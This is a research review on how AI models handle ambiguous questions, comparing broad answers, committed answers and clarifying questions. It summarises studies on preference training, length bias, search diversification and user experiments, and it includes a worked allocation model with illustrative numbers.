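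A vague answer in this study makes many thin claims about one question, which is different from covering several readings. For example, the question about clarifying questions has one fairly clear meaning, and the vague answer lists its subtopics. But many of the "readings" in the Reddit lists are close to subtopics, so a vague answer would probably score well against those lists. A preference for vagueness could therefore raise measured coverage even if all raters read each question the same way.

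Bharadwaj and colleagues did not use the retrained preference models to train a language model, so their results can't show whether such a model's answers would have covered fewer readings.

### Why longer answers win

Longer answers have more room for extra readings, so a preference for length could increase coverage as a side effect. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, analysed 26,804 choices that more than 700 clinicians made between answers to medical questions. The clinicians didn't know which of 13 models had written each answer. The answers they chose were systematically longer than the ones they rejected.

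The researchers also tried to predict the clinicians' choices in 5,168 comparisons with detailed ratings. They measured each prediction's fit with a pseudo-R², where 0 means the information didn't help. Predictions based on length, clarity and completeness had a pseudo-R² of 0.588, slightly higher than the 0.551 for those based on accuracy and harmlessness. Using all the information, including whether an answer refused or told the user to seek care, gave 0.731.

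These figures don't show that answers won the comparisons because of their length. Longer answers may have contained more useful information, and clinicians have good reason to value completeness. But clinicians gave a failing accuracy score to about 50% of the longer answers and 24% of the shorter ones, perhaps partly because harder cases led to longer answers.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* comes closer to separating length from content by comparing answers with longer versions that GPT-4o wrote after being told to change nothing else. People chose the longer version only 33.7% of the time, while preference models chose it 60.1% of the time. Raters may like the content that usually comes with length, and preference models may then learn to reward length even when it adds nothing.

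This can't fully explain the Reddit results, because the models had to answer in five sentences or fewer. They might have learned to mention many aspects of a subject from longer answers and kept doing so in short ones, but none of these studies tested that.

### What raters don't see

Raters usually judge only the next message in a conversation. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) point out in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* that this makes a clarifying question hard to judge, because the rater never sees the answer the question would lead to.

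In the three-reading example, a clarifying question is worth nothing by itself, so it loses every comparison with the thin answer. This would change if raters could reply to the question and judge the full answer that followed. If that answer were worth 10, minus 1 for the effort of replying, the clarifying question would beat the thin answer every time.

Zhang, Knox and Choi speculate that single-turn ratings lead models to assume one reading, since raters may prefer a complete but presumptuous answer over a clarifying question. The same preference could also explain why models cover several readings. A confident answer to one reading looks complete to raters who don't notice a second, but a broad answer looks better to raters who have both in mind. Single-turn rating discourages clarifying questions in either case, but it doesn't determine whether the model commits to one reading or covers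 several.

To test their method, the researchers trained three small models on factual questions with simulated users. They scored each clarifying question by whether the model's later answers matched what the users wanted. These models scored 4.4 to 5.6 points higher out of 100 on matching the expected answers than models trained with an existing single-turn preference model. All of these models always asked a question first, so the result shows that single-turn ratings are poor at picking out useful clarifying questions, but not that those ratings make models cover more readings.

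*How Do LLMs Ask Questions?*, by Jung, Mun and colleagues, describes more direct evidence that preference data can discourage questions. In an earlier study, Shaikh and colleagues repeated the training of a model called Zephyr. Preference data made the model ask fewer questions, both because the data contained few questions and because raters disliked them.

Jung and colleagues also compared models at different stages of training, using posts from r/NoStupidQuestions. The base versions of OLMo 2 and Qwen 3, which had only learned to continue text, asked for information or confirmation more often than the versions trained as assistants. With Llama 4, the assistant version asked more often. So assistant training doesn't always discourage questions, and the choice of data or method probably matters. Su and Cardie call for training that rewards models for asking clarifying questions and openly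 acknowledging when a request is underspecified, as well as for accuracy.

### Models before and after training

*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) is the closest before-and-after comparison of breadth. It compares the base version of Llama 2, an older Meta model, with the chat version on 434 controversial yes-or-no questions and 50 open-ended questions partly drawn from forums such as Reddit.

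The base model's answers to the controversial questions averaged 37 words and usually argued for "yes" or "no". The chat model's answers averaged 412 words and were much more likely to present both sides. A single chat answer often combined useful information that was spread across several of the base model's answers. The chat model rarely lost useful content, but its answers to the same question were more alike than the base model's. This resembles the Reddit finding that each answer is broad but different models leave out many of the same readings.

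The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of preference training, because the chat version was also trained to imitate example answers. Lake and colleagues found that examples in the prompt alone could have a similar effect. When they added three questions with human-written answers, the base model's average answer grew from 37 to 203 words without further training. The base model could evidently already write longer, more helpful answers, and later training may have mainly made it do so more often.

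The effect also varies between assistants. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI chat model, averaged only 98 words on the same controversial questions. Presenting both sides of a question is also different from covering several readings of it.

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) uses the term "Overton pluralism" for giving the whole range of reasonable answers in one response. It suggests that RLHF may push models towards this if users prefer it, but says this needs more study. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes deliberately training a single small model to give several perspectives. Rewards can therefore produce breadth when developers aim for it, but this doesn't show that ordinary ratings do so by accident.

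None of these studies counted the readings in a model's answers before and after preference training, so the idea that ratings caused the breadth in the Reddit study is still a conjecture. There is evidence for several of the steps it depends on.

### Causes other than ratings

Models may have learned to give broad answers from the text they were first trained on. Encyclopedias, textbooks and pages of frequently asked questions address many readers at once, so an article on chiropractors might cover their title, training and legal powers. A model that imitates this style would cover several readings even if no rater had rewarded it for doing so. The effect of three example answers on Llama 2 is consistent with this, but those examples showed the model how an assistant should reply, so the effect doesn't establish what it had learned from reference works.

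A model may also cover more readings because it knows less about the asker, as when the models in the Reddit study saw only the titles of posts. Covering several readings is a sensible response to that uncertainty, and it could happen even if the ratings had no flaws. It is also sensible when the asker may never reply, because leaving out a reading could mean that they never get the answer they wanted.

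These explanations can all be true, but they lead to different predictions. If missing context is the main cause, models should answer more narrowly when given the rest of the Reddit post. If the main cause is a habit from training, their answers should stay broad even when the extra text makes the asker's meaning clear. Jung and colleagues gave models both the title and the body, but they counted the questions in the models' responses, not the readings those responses covered.

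## When does covering several readings serve the asker best?

Covering several readings helps the asker only if the words used on the extra readings do more good than they would in a fuller answer to the most likely reading. The simple mathematical model below uses invented numbers to show which facts about a question should determine the choice between breadth and depth.

### Dividing 200 words

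Suppose an answerer has W words to divide among a question's readings. The asker meant reading i with probability pᵢ. If that reading gets wᵢ words, they are worth v(wᵢ) to an asker who meant it and nothing to anyone else. The answerer wants the split with the highest expected value:

expected value = Σ pᵢ v(wᵢ), where Σ wᵢ = W

Assume for now that each extra word on a reading helps a little less than the one before. If moving a word from one reading to another would raise the expected value, the answerer hasn't found the best split yet. At the best split, the last word on every covered reading therefore adds the same amount:

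pᵢ v′(wᵢ) = λ

Here v′ is the value of one more word, and λ is the amount that one more word would add, which is the same for every covered reading. A reading gets no words if even the first would add less than λ.

For example, let the value of spending w words on a reading be v(w) = ln(1 + w/50). The first 50 words are worth 0.69 and the next 50 add 0.41. After w words, one more adds about 1/(50 + w). Suppose someone asks whether chiropractors are doctors, and the answerer has 200 words. The answerer thinks there is a 60% chance that the question is about training, a 30% chance that it is about prescribing and a 10% chance that it is about the title.

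The best split is 150 words on training, 50 on prescribing and none on the title. The last word written about training adds 0.6/200 = 0.003, and the last word written about prescribing adds the same amount, 0.3/100 = 0.003. The first word about the title would add only 0.1/50 = 0.002.

| Words on training, prescribing, title | Value if the probabilities are 60%, 30%, 10% | Value if all three are equally likely |
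|---|---|---|
| 200, 0, 0 | 0.97 | 0.54 |
| 150, 50, 0 | 1.04 | 0.69 |
| 120, 60, 20 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| 67, 67, 67 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Covering several readings suits poorly posed questions, but it wastes words on clear ones. When three readings are equally likely, splitting the answer equally among them is best by a wide margin. When one is much more likely than the others, an equal split is worse than relying on training alone.

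The number of readings worth covering also depends on the answer's length. With the uneven probabilities, an answer of up to 50 words should deal only with training. A longer one should also mention prescribing, and one of more than 350 words should mention the title too. A tight word limit should therefore lead an answerer to cover fewer readings, as the Reddit researchers expected with their five-sentence limit.

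The calculation changes when the same sentences serve several readings. Suppose 100 of the 200 words explain what chiropractors are licensed to do, and this is equally useful under all three readings. The other 100 words are then best spent on training, and the answer is worth 1.41. Every asker gets something useful, and the most likely reading still gets the most detail. Compatible readings can often share sentences in this way, while rival readings usually need separate ones.

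### When a short answer is no use

The case for dividing an answer among several readings depends on the assumption that the first few words on each reading help the most. That seems plausible for "Why don't cashiers just have chairs?", where one sentence may satisfy the asker. It is much less plausible for someone who wants to know how to appeal a decision, because half the steps may be useless without the rest.

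Suppose instead that an answer is worth 0 below 150 words and 1 from there on. Splitting 200 words equally among the three readings is worth 0, since each gets only 67. Spending at least 150 words on the training reading is worth 0.6. Even if all three readings are equally likely, committing to one is worth 0.33 and the equal split is still worth 0. Serving two readings takes 300 words, and serving all three takes 450. The rule about equal marginal value no longer finds the best split, because it relies on diminishing returns.

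At the opposite extreme, v reaches its full value with the first relevant remark, so the most useful answer touches on as many readings as possible. The Reddit study's coverage measure scores answers this way, but it also treats every listed reading as equally likely. A coverage of 77% is good for askers only if a passing remark on their reading is enough for them.

### Choosing results for "Flash"

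Search engines faced a similar problem with links instead of words. Someone who searches for "Flash" may want Adobe's Flash player, the hero Flash Gordon or a village in Britain. Agrawal, Gollapudi and colleagues (2009), in *Diversifying Search Results*, set out to maximise the chance that the average user finds at least one useful page in a set S:

P(S | q) = Σ P(c | q) × (1 − Π (1 − V(d | q, c)))

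P(c | q) is the probability that a user who types query q means category c, and V(d | q, c) is the probability that page d satisfies that user. The product of 1 − V(d | q, c) over all the pages in the set is the probability that every page fails that user. A second good page about the Flash player adds little, because the first already satisfies most people who wanted the player.

Agrawal and colleagues reject giving each meaning a share of the results equal to its share of users. If 60% of users want the player, that rule fills six of ten places with pages about the player, although the official site alone would satisfy most of those users. Their formula can leave a meaning out completely when users who want a more common one still need better pages.

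In one worked example, 70% of users mean one thing and 30% another. The best page for the majority would satisfy half of them, and the next best only a fifth. Three other pages would each satisfy a third of the minority. The best list of five therefore gives two places to the majority and three to the minority. Similarly, if ten words settle whether chiropractors can prescribe, a written answer can include them even when few askers want to know.

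Dang's (2014) dissertation defends proportional shares, treating a list of results as diverse when it has them. Proportional shares lose little in the chiropractor example, where a 120, 60, 20 split has a value of 1.00 and the best split has a value of 1.04.

Agrawal and colleagues tested their method for diversifying search results by asking crowdworkers which of three meanings they associated with each of 200 queries. The workers then rated the results for that meaning. They disagreed about the meaning of more than 70% of the queries. The diversified top five results scored 0.869 out of 1 and a commercial search engine's scored 0.860, with each meaning weighted by how many workers chose it. The gain is small, though the queries seem to have been ambiguous.

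The formula assumes that one useful page is enough. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that it would have to change for someone who wants several opinions of a product. Welch, Cho and Olston object that most work on diversification makes the same assumption, even though people who want to learn about a subject often need more than one page.

Lim, Sanner and Guo (2012), in *On the Mathematical Relationship between Expected n-call@k and the Relevance vs. Diversity*, studied a measure that makes the assumption adjustable. It counts a list of k results as a success only if at least n of them are relevant. A smaller n encourages more diversity. Suppose a list has three places and the meanings have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. If users need only one relevant page, a list with one page for each meaning satisfies everyone. If they need three, a requirement that works like the 150-word threshold,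 the best list has three pages on the most common meaning and satisfies 60% of users.

### Sampling many options or a few

Decision researchers study a related problem, the breadth–depth dilemma, in which someone has to divide a limited budget for gathering information before seeing any results. *Heuristics and optimal solutions to the breadth–depth dilemma* (Moreno-Bote, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues, 2020) solves a version in which each option has an unknown chance of success. The decision-maker divides a fixed number of trials among the options, sees which trials succeeded, and then picks the option that looks best.

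With up to about five trials, it is best to try a different option each time. With more, the best number of options grows only with the square root of the number of trials. With 100 trials, for example, it is best to test 10 options 10 times each rather than 100 options once each. It is better to try more options when good ones are rare, and to test a few carefully when good ones are common.

People roughly follow this pattern. In *Balance between breadth and depth in human many-alternative decisions* (Vidal, Soto-Faraco and colleagues, 2022), people received coins to buy sample apricots from up to 32 suppliers before placing a large order with one. With two or three coins, they tried nearly as many suppliers as they had coins. With the most coins, they tried only about 0.4 suppliers per coin. They spread their coins over the chosen suppliers more evenly than they should have, but did only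 slightly worse as a result.

In the chiropractor example, a short answer should be the narrow one, so short answers shouldn't always be broad and long ones narrow. A buyer can settle for any good supplier, and trying several gives more chances to find one, but an asker who wants to know about prescribing can't settle for an excellent account of training. The buyer also starts with no reason to favour any supplier, while an answerer often has a good idea of which reading is most likely.

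In both problems, the number of options worth covering rises with the budget, and it is often right to ignore some even when there is room to cover each one briefly.

### Reading time and wrong answers

The analysis so far has ignored the time the asker spends reading. If the asker reads the whole answer, that time depends on its total length, however the answerer divides it among the readings. The answerer should stop when the next word would add less than the time to read it is worth. If that time is valued at 0.003 per word, the best length for the chiropractor answer is 200 words, but at 0.006 it is 50 words, all about training. An impatient asker is therefore better off with an answer that commits to one reading, for much the same reason that the barista who is out of iced tea doesn't list every drink. Headings weaken this argument because they let people skip what they don't need.

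The model also leaves out the harm that an answer to the wrong reading can do. Saparina and Lapata (2025) warn in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* that silently committing to one interpretation frustrates users and creates safety risks when the interpretation is wrong.

Suppose an answer that leaves out a reading does harm h to each asker who meant that reading. Committing silently to training then loses 0.4h on average, and the 150, 50, 0 split loses 0.1h. The equal split loses nothing this way, but it does better than the 150, 50, 0 split only when h is above 1.9, which is more than a full 200-word answer is worth to an asker who meant the reading it covers.

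A ten-word warning that the answer doesn't deal with the title lowers the value of the 150, 50, 0 split by about 0.03, much less than covering the title would. If the warning prevents the harm, it is worthwhile once h is above about 0.3. So the risk of misleading people is a strong reason to say which reading an answer addresses, but a weaker reason to answer them all. For compatible readings, h may be close to zero, and even the warning may be unnecessary.

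### When to ask instead

An answerer who asks which reading was meant can then spend all 200 words on it. That answer is worth ln 5, or 1.61, minus d, the value lost to the exchange. The best answer without asking is worth 1.04, so asking is better if d is below about 0.57, roughly the value of the first 38 words on the right reading. The loss includes the time the asker spends reading the clarifying question, replying and waiting, as well as the chance that the asker gives up. The gain of 0.57 is what Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, call the value of a question.

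Asking a clarifying question becomes more worthwhile as the number of likely readings grows. With three equally likely readings, it is worth asking if the penalty for asking is no more than 0.76. With nine, about the number in a typical Reddit list, the best direct answer still divides its words equally, but each reading gets 22 words and the answer is worth only 0.37. A clarifying question would then be worth asking even with a penalty of 1.2.

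When people are unsure what an asker wants, they seem to consider how long a full answer would be. In *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026), 125 people chose replies to questions such as "What drinks do you have?" They could list everything, list only the cocktails or only the soft drinks, or ask what the customer wanted. Being unsure of the customer's taste made people more likely to list everything when the menu was short and more likely to ask when it was long.

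The researchers explain this with expected regret, the amount someone stands to lose on average by acting now instead of with full information. In their model, a list of the right kind of drink is worth 1 and a list of the wrong kind is worth 0. A full list is always worth 1 minus a penalty for giving it. The expected regret of the best reply is therefore the chance of guessing wrong or the penalty for the full list, whichever is smaller. It is high only when the answerer is unsure and the menu is long.

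Their second experiment was about instructions, such as a friend's request to fetch a pot from "the cabinet" in a kitchen with one, two or three cabinets. People rated a question much more likely with two cabinets than with one, but a third cabinet made no clear difference. Questions were also somewhat more likely when a mistake would be more serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer.

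Asking first is less useful if the asker can easily correct a wrong answer. Suppose the answerer spends 200 words on training, and the 40% of askers who meant something else reply to say so and then get their own full answer. If making a correction subtracts c from the value to an asker and replying to a clarifying question subtracts d, the expected value is 1.61 − 0.4c for answering first and 1.61 − d for asking first. Answering first is better when c is less than 2.5d.

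In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) built this comparison into a system called REVOIR. It estimates the value of asking a clarifying question and of answering, subtracts a penalty for the burden each would put on the user, and picks the option with the higher score. The burden can include reading a question, writing a reply and receiving the wrong response. In their tests on ambiguous questions, messages carried no penalty up to a word limit, and beyond it the penalty rose steadily with length.

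Another model simulated the users in these tests. When these simulated users could correct an answer, REVOIR running on a small Llama model asked fewer questions, and its total of questions and corrections fell, while the totals for the other methods in that comparison rose.

All this assumes that askers notice when an answer has missed their meaning. If half of the 40% don't notice, a fifth of all askers never get the answer they wanted, which lowers the expected value by 0.32, not counting any harm.

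### Askers who haven't settled on a reading

The probabilities in the model represent the answerer's uncertainty about which reading the asker means, on the assumption that the asker already knows. But some askers are still working that out, like the Reddit user who wasn't sure what the question about literature without humans meant.

A clarifying question is worth less to these askers. If only half of askers can say which reading they want, and the rest get the best divided answer instead, a question is worthwhile only if its penalty is below 0.28. Breadth is worth more, since even a sentence on each reading can show people what they could ask. Someone thinking vaguely about training may realise that prescribing is what matters for their bad back. The formula assigns no value to the sentence on prescribing, because it counts those words as useless to anyone who started with training in mind.

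Moreno-Bote and colleagues also studied a version of their problem in which the decision-maker sees some results before using the whole budget. The best plan then usually starts with more options and concentrates later trials on the ones that have done well. A chatbot can do something similar by giving a sentence or two on each likely reading, then a fuller answer once the asker shows interest in one. This works only if the asker replies.

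### Terms that people disagree about

Some words have several meanings because people disagree about what they should mean. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) uses the term "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a model settles on one of a word's several legitimate interpretations, bypassing the ways people would normally argue about the meaning. The definition excludes words with one clearly correct sense in context.

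A hiring manager might ask a model which of several candidates is most "qualified", which could mean most productive, best at leading or most likely to work well with the team. If the model names a candidate without mentioning the other meanings, the manager may think the choice was objective when it depended on a value judgement. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this normative smuggling. Similarly, someone who asks what "privacy" means could get a good account of privacy as control over personal information and never learn that others define it as freedom from surveillance.

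The allocation model can't represent this loss well. The manager may have had no reading in mind, in which case there is no correct one to guess, and the language model's answer may determine which one the manager adopts. The formula also counts only the asker's benefit, although the meaning of "qualified" affects the candidates too.

People constantly decide what ambiguous words mean, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that models differ because they answer on an enormous scale, users often treat their answers as final, and there is usually no procedure for challenging them. A court that decides what a word means has to give reasons, and the losing side can appeal.

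The argument about scale is the strongest of the three, as the chiropractor example shows. Leaving out the title is right in each conversation, but if every model applies the same cut-off to every asker, nobody reads about the title, although one asker in ten wanted to. Similarly, a reasonable definition of "privacy" could gradually drop out of use because it was never quite likely enough for a model to mention, whereas on a forum someone else might bring it up.

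Gur-Arieh and colleagues offer a taxonomy with examples but do not measure how often these harms occur. They accept that models often have to choose one interpretation to be useful.

A long list can also fail to help the asker. A manager who gets nine definitions of "qualified" still has to pick a candidate, and may know no more about any of the definitions than before. If a definition needs a certain amount of detail before anyone can apply it, dividing the answer equally could leave all nine unusable. *Optimal Allocation of Finite Sampling Capacity in Accumulator Models* cites research in which people facing many options quickly narrowed them to between two and five, and sometimes chose worse when they had more than six. That research wasn't about definitions, but it gives some reason to doubt that a longer list respects the asker more.

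A model that lists several readings still influences the asker, because it decides which meanings to include and how to describe them. The list may not protect the asker's own thinking either. Gur-Arieh and colleagues worry about museum chatbots that tell visitors what a painting means, and a chatbot that recites five interpretations could discourage reflection just as much.

One suggestion for borderline cases is to give something shorter than a full list of readings. Suppose an automated tax assistant gives a yes-or-no answer about whether an expense is deductible, and the taxpayer later learns that the courts disagree. The taxpayer may need a brief explanation of why the case could go either way.

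In the chiropractor example, using 30 of the 200 words for such a map would lower the value of the rest from 1.04 to 0.94, which isn't worthwhile if the asker only wants to know about training. For the hiring manager, 30 words might be enough to say that "qualified" could mean productivity or leadership, that the two favour different candidates, and that the manager has to decide which matters more.

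## How do askers fare with broad answers, committed answers and clarifying questions?

A clarifying question is worth asking only if it leads to a better answer that the asker can use well. Researchers have more often measured whether people like being asked. For instance, Reddit askers' replies show whether some of them were satisfied, but not what they did with the answers.

No experiment seems to have compared how the same askers fare with a broad answer, a committed answer and a clarifying question. In the available studies, researchers compared two of these responses or asked people which one they would choose. The results suggest that people tend to like clarifying questions, but provide much less evidence that the questions lead to better decisions.

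### Which response people choose

*Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) describes a preference test with 100 ambiguous factual questions. For each one, three people chose between seeing the answers to every reading and answering a clarifying question to get the one answer that fitted. The majority preferred the clarifying question in 59 cases and the full set of answers in 33, with no majority in the other 8.

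All three people chose the clarifying question in 23 cases and the full set in 5. Those five questions each had at most three readings, which fits the idea that asking is more worthwhile when a question has more readings. But these people were judging someone else's question, so they didn't need the answer themselves.

*AQuA* comes closest to comparing all three responses. For each of 200 questions about images, three people chose between answering directly, listing the possibilities and asking for clarification. When the question was clear on its own or from context, their choice matched the dataset's recommendation to answer directly in 98 of 100 cases.

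People agreed less about the ambiguous questions. The dataset recommends listing the answers when two or three objects in the image fit the question, and asking a clarifying question when five or more do. People agreed with each recommendation in 32 of 50 cases. Many of the disagreements involved three or four plausible objects, so there doesn't seem to be a sharp point at which a list becomes too long. The test shows what people think an answerer should do, but nobody measured which response left an asker better off.

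*Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification* (2020) studied people with real needs on a search engine that offered clickable options for narrowing a query. Dissatisfaction was 16.6% lower in sessions where people used these options than across the search engine as a whole. The difference may partly reflect who chose to use them, and the paper warns that the comparison isn't fully representative.

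In 7.3% of interactions with the options, people clicked more than one. Some may have picked the wrong option first, but others may have wanted answers to several readings of the question, in which case a broad answer could have suited them better.

### Answering first or asking first

*Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports four Google studies of a health assistant that asks users for more context. Participants used it for their own health questions.

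| Participants | What they compared | What they preferred |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | An immediate answer followed by questions, or at least four questions before any answer | 8 preferred questions first |
| 11 | An assistant that answered and asked questions, or an ordinary model | 6 preferred the assistant, 3 the ordinary model, 1 neither |
| 12 | The answer above the questions, or in a separate panel beside them | 6 preferred the panel, 4 the single column, 1 neither |
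| 130 | An assistant that asked questions and showed its answer in a side panel, or ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash | The assistant was more helpful and better tailored, but there was no clear preference for future use |

In the first study, all the participants wanted to know what was causing their symptoms. Some said that answering questions first felt more like a real conversation or a visit to a doctor. But many also wanted to know how to manage a condition. The researchers thought these requests might need less narrowing, so they made later versions of the assistant answer immediately as well as ask questions.

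In the second study, only one of ten people directly answered the assistant's questions. The assistant's replies were long and the questions didn't always appear in the same place, so people overlooked them or thought they were optional. One participant described them as "just questions for me to ask myself". Adding a clarifying question to a broad answer may not help much if people can't tell that they're meant to reply.

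The side panel in the third study was meant to fix this. People disagreed about the layout, but everyone preferred seeing the answer from the start to clicking a button for it.

The fourth study gave the clearest results. Each of the 130 participants used both systems, in random order. When they rated each system separately, they were more satisfied with the assistant on five of six measures, including how efficiently they got useful information. When they compared the two directly, they preferred the assistant for its helpfulness, the relevance of its questions, its tailoring and its understanding of their goals. They had no clear preference on efficiency, ease of use or help in achieving their goal.

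Conversations about symptoms averaged 5.0 turns with the assistant and 3.3 with the ordinary model. On other health topics, conversations with the assistant were shorter, averaging 3.4 turns compared with 4.4 for the ordinary model, but this difference could be due to chance. People were evidently willing to have longer conversations when they could see why the details mattered.

The two systems in the fourth study also had different layouts, so the clarifying questions may not account for all of the difference in results. The final assistant showed an answer from the start, so the study didn't test how people felt about waiting for one. Only the first study did, with ten people. None of the four studies measured whether participants reached the right conclusion about their health, and the researchers had told them not to act on the information.

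### Two questions and a planted mistake

In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested what people do with an answer after a clarifying question. They gave each of 180 people three everyday decisions from a set of six: buying earbuds, installing a smart lock, planning a trip to New York, renting an apartment, buying a car and arranging a group dinner.

Each decision had three parts, and each part had a fixed requirement and an open preference. The smart lock, for example, had to be installed within a week, but the person could fit it themselves or have someone else do it. Half the participants answered two questions about their preferences before the assistant replied, and the other half got a reply straight away. All replies were about 200 words long.

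If the assistant hadn't asked about a preference, the experimenters' program chose one of two options at random, so the group that was asked no questions received committed answers based on guesses.

Each participant saw one reply that met every requirement and two that each broke one requirement. In one faulty reply about the lock, the assistant recommended that the person fit it themselves, as they had wanted, but the mounting bracket would take two weeks to arrive. The requirements stayed on the screen, so participants could find the mistake without outside knowledge. They either accepted the reply unchanged or chose parts to change and wrote a request to the assistant.

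| Measure | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Felt that the assistant understood what mattered to them (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Satisfaction with the assistant (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Felt a need to double-check (out of 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Average time reviewing a reply | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct replies accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty replies accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
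| Faulty replies where the person's request named the mistake | 38% | 30% |

All these differences except the last (p = 0.14) were statistically significant. Average review time fell by about half a standard deviation (d = −0.54), and overall acceptance of replies rose by just over a third of one (d = 0.38). The groups did not differ clearly in their ratings of trust, usefulness or mental effort.

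People who answered clarifying questions were more willing to accept both correct and faulty replies. The gap between the two acceptance rates was 22 percentage points without questions and 24 with them, so the questions barely helped people distinguish correct replies from faulty ones.

Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because the replies suited people better. With three random guesses, a reply had a one-in-eight chance of matching all of someone's preferences. Asking two questions left only one guess and raised the chance to one in two. People who had answered questions asked for a different option because of taste in 11% of cases, compared with 19% for the other group. An answerer who could guess preferences better than chance would have narrowed this gap.

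People in the group without questions may also have rejected some faulty replies because they disliked an option, without noticing the mistake. Naming the mistake is a better test of whether they noticed it, and the difference between the groups on that measure could be due to chance.

The stronger evidence that questions can make people less careful is a comparison within the group that answered them. These people accepted 60% of faulty replies and named the mistake in 23% when it was in a part of the decision that the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% and 37% when it was in a part the assistant hadn't asked about. That 37% is almost the same as the 38% for people who had answered no questions. People seem to have become less careful mainly about the topics they had already discussed, although they spent less time on the whole reply.

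Zheng and colleagues offer two main explanations. Answering a question may make that part of the decision feel settled, or people may look less closely at a paragraph that reflects their own choice. The experiment can't separate these, because the assistant always used people's answers in its reply. Researchers could test them by giving some people an equally well-matched reply without asking them anything first.

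In this experiment, the assistant understood each reply correctly but then broke a separate requirement, so its mistakes were unrelated to ambiguity. A clarifying question can therefore identify the right reading and still be followed by a bad answer. People may miss other kinds of mistake even more often. In a pilot with 21 people, six found a broken requirement but only one found a factual error, which is why the main experiment used broken requirements.

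The clarifying questions were also good. The researchers had selected them from a larger set, and participants gave them average usefulness ratings of 7.7 and 8.0 out of 10. Zheng and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Zou and colleagues that good clarifying questions improved people's search performance and poor ones hindered it. Participants' decisions also had no real consequences for them, and they might have checked more carefully if they were really renting the apartment.

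### When the right answer is available

In a trial by Bean and colleagues, members of the public used chatbots to work through medical scenarios. According to Sayres and colleagues' summary, the chatbots were highly accurate when given the scenarios directly. When people acted out the scenarios with the same chatbots, accuracy at identifying the condition fell by more than half, to about the level of people without a chatbot.

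Sayres and colleagues blame this mostly on people's difficulty in giving the chatbot the necessary context, which a good clarifying question could help with. A broad answer can fail even when it lists the right condition, because the user may choose another one.

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) tested how well people choose from lists. The study had 450 participants across three tasks, with 50 in each version of each task. Some saw a fixed number of a model's best guesses, others saw a list that was shorter when the model was more certain, and a control group saw no list.

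People with fixed-length lists were mostly more accurate than those without a list, and people with adjustable lists were more accurate still, although both kinds of list contained the right answer equally often. The advantage of adjustable over fixed lists was 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations and was statistically significant in all three tasks.

People made better decisions with the adjustable lists than with the other kind, even though both were equally likely to include the right answer. This could be because the adjustable lists were shorter on average or because their length showed how certain the model was. The lists contained possible answers to one question, not readings of an ambiguous one, but the result supports listing several possibilities only when there is real doubt between them.

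### Longer answers and confidence

Broad answers are often longer, and length can affect how much people believe an answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked 179 people to estimate the chance that a model's answers were right. Each answer came with a long explanation, a short one or none. For GPT-3.5, the median length was 115 words for long explanations and 34 for short ones.

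People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The chance that someone rated a right answer higher than a wrong one averaged 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgement would score 1.

The model's wording also strongly affected people's confidence, which was lower when an answer began with "I am not sure" than with "I am somewhat sure". When Steyvers and colleagues analysed only the cases where the wording matched the model's level of certainty, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't become more accurate, probably because most didn't know enough about the subjects to find a better answer.

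Askers may find it easier to act on uncertainty about what their question meant than on uncertainty about a fact, because they know what they meant even if they don't know the subject. None of these experiments tested whether people correct a wrong assumption when an answer states it.

Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, tested whether the length of an answer affects how well people catch mistakes in it. They gave 24 people language-model answers to 15 reasoning problems. For seven of the problems, the answer reached a wrong conclusion. They sorted the answers, which ranged from 42 to 150 words, into three groups by length, and estimated that people would catch a mistake 54% of the time in medium answers, 31% in long ones and 25% in short ones.

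These results don't establish an ideal length. The 95% confidence intervals were wide, at 36% to 71% for medium answers and 17% to 49% for long ones. The seven faulty answers were split between three groups, so each estimate depends on only two or three problems, and some problems may have been easier than others.

Both experiments varied how much a model said about a single answer, not how many interpretations of the question it covered. A long answer that covers many interpretations could similarly make people confident in the sentence or two about the one they meant, but nobody seems to have tested this.

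### How much effort each response takes

*Less or More* (2025) measured how long people took to act on a model's recommendations on very small devices. Explanations slowed them down, but always showing a structured explanation added less than half as much time as always showing an unstructured one. Clear formatting might also make broad answers faster to use, although these explanations supported a recommendation and didn't cover different readings of a question.

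People may also be willing to answer more questions than developers expect. *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (2020) describes an online experiment in which people looked for a particular product by answering a system's questions. They answered 11 to 21 questions on average. Most continued until they reached the product, but some stopped because they were tired or the questions seemed irrelevant. Between 66% and 84% found the system helpful.

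However, 12% to 17% of their answers contradicted the description of the product they were looking for. If mistakes were independent and equally likely on every question, someone answering two questions would have a 23% to 31% chance of getting at least one wrong. A wrong answer could then lead the system to commit to the wrong reading. A test with simulated users who always answer correctly would miss this problem.

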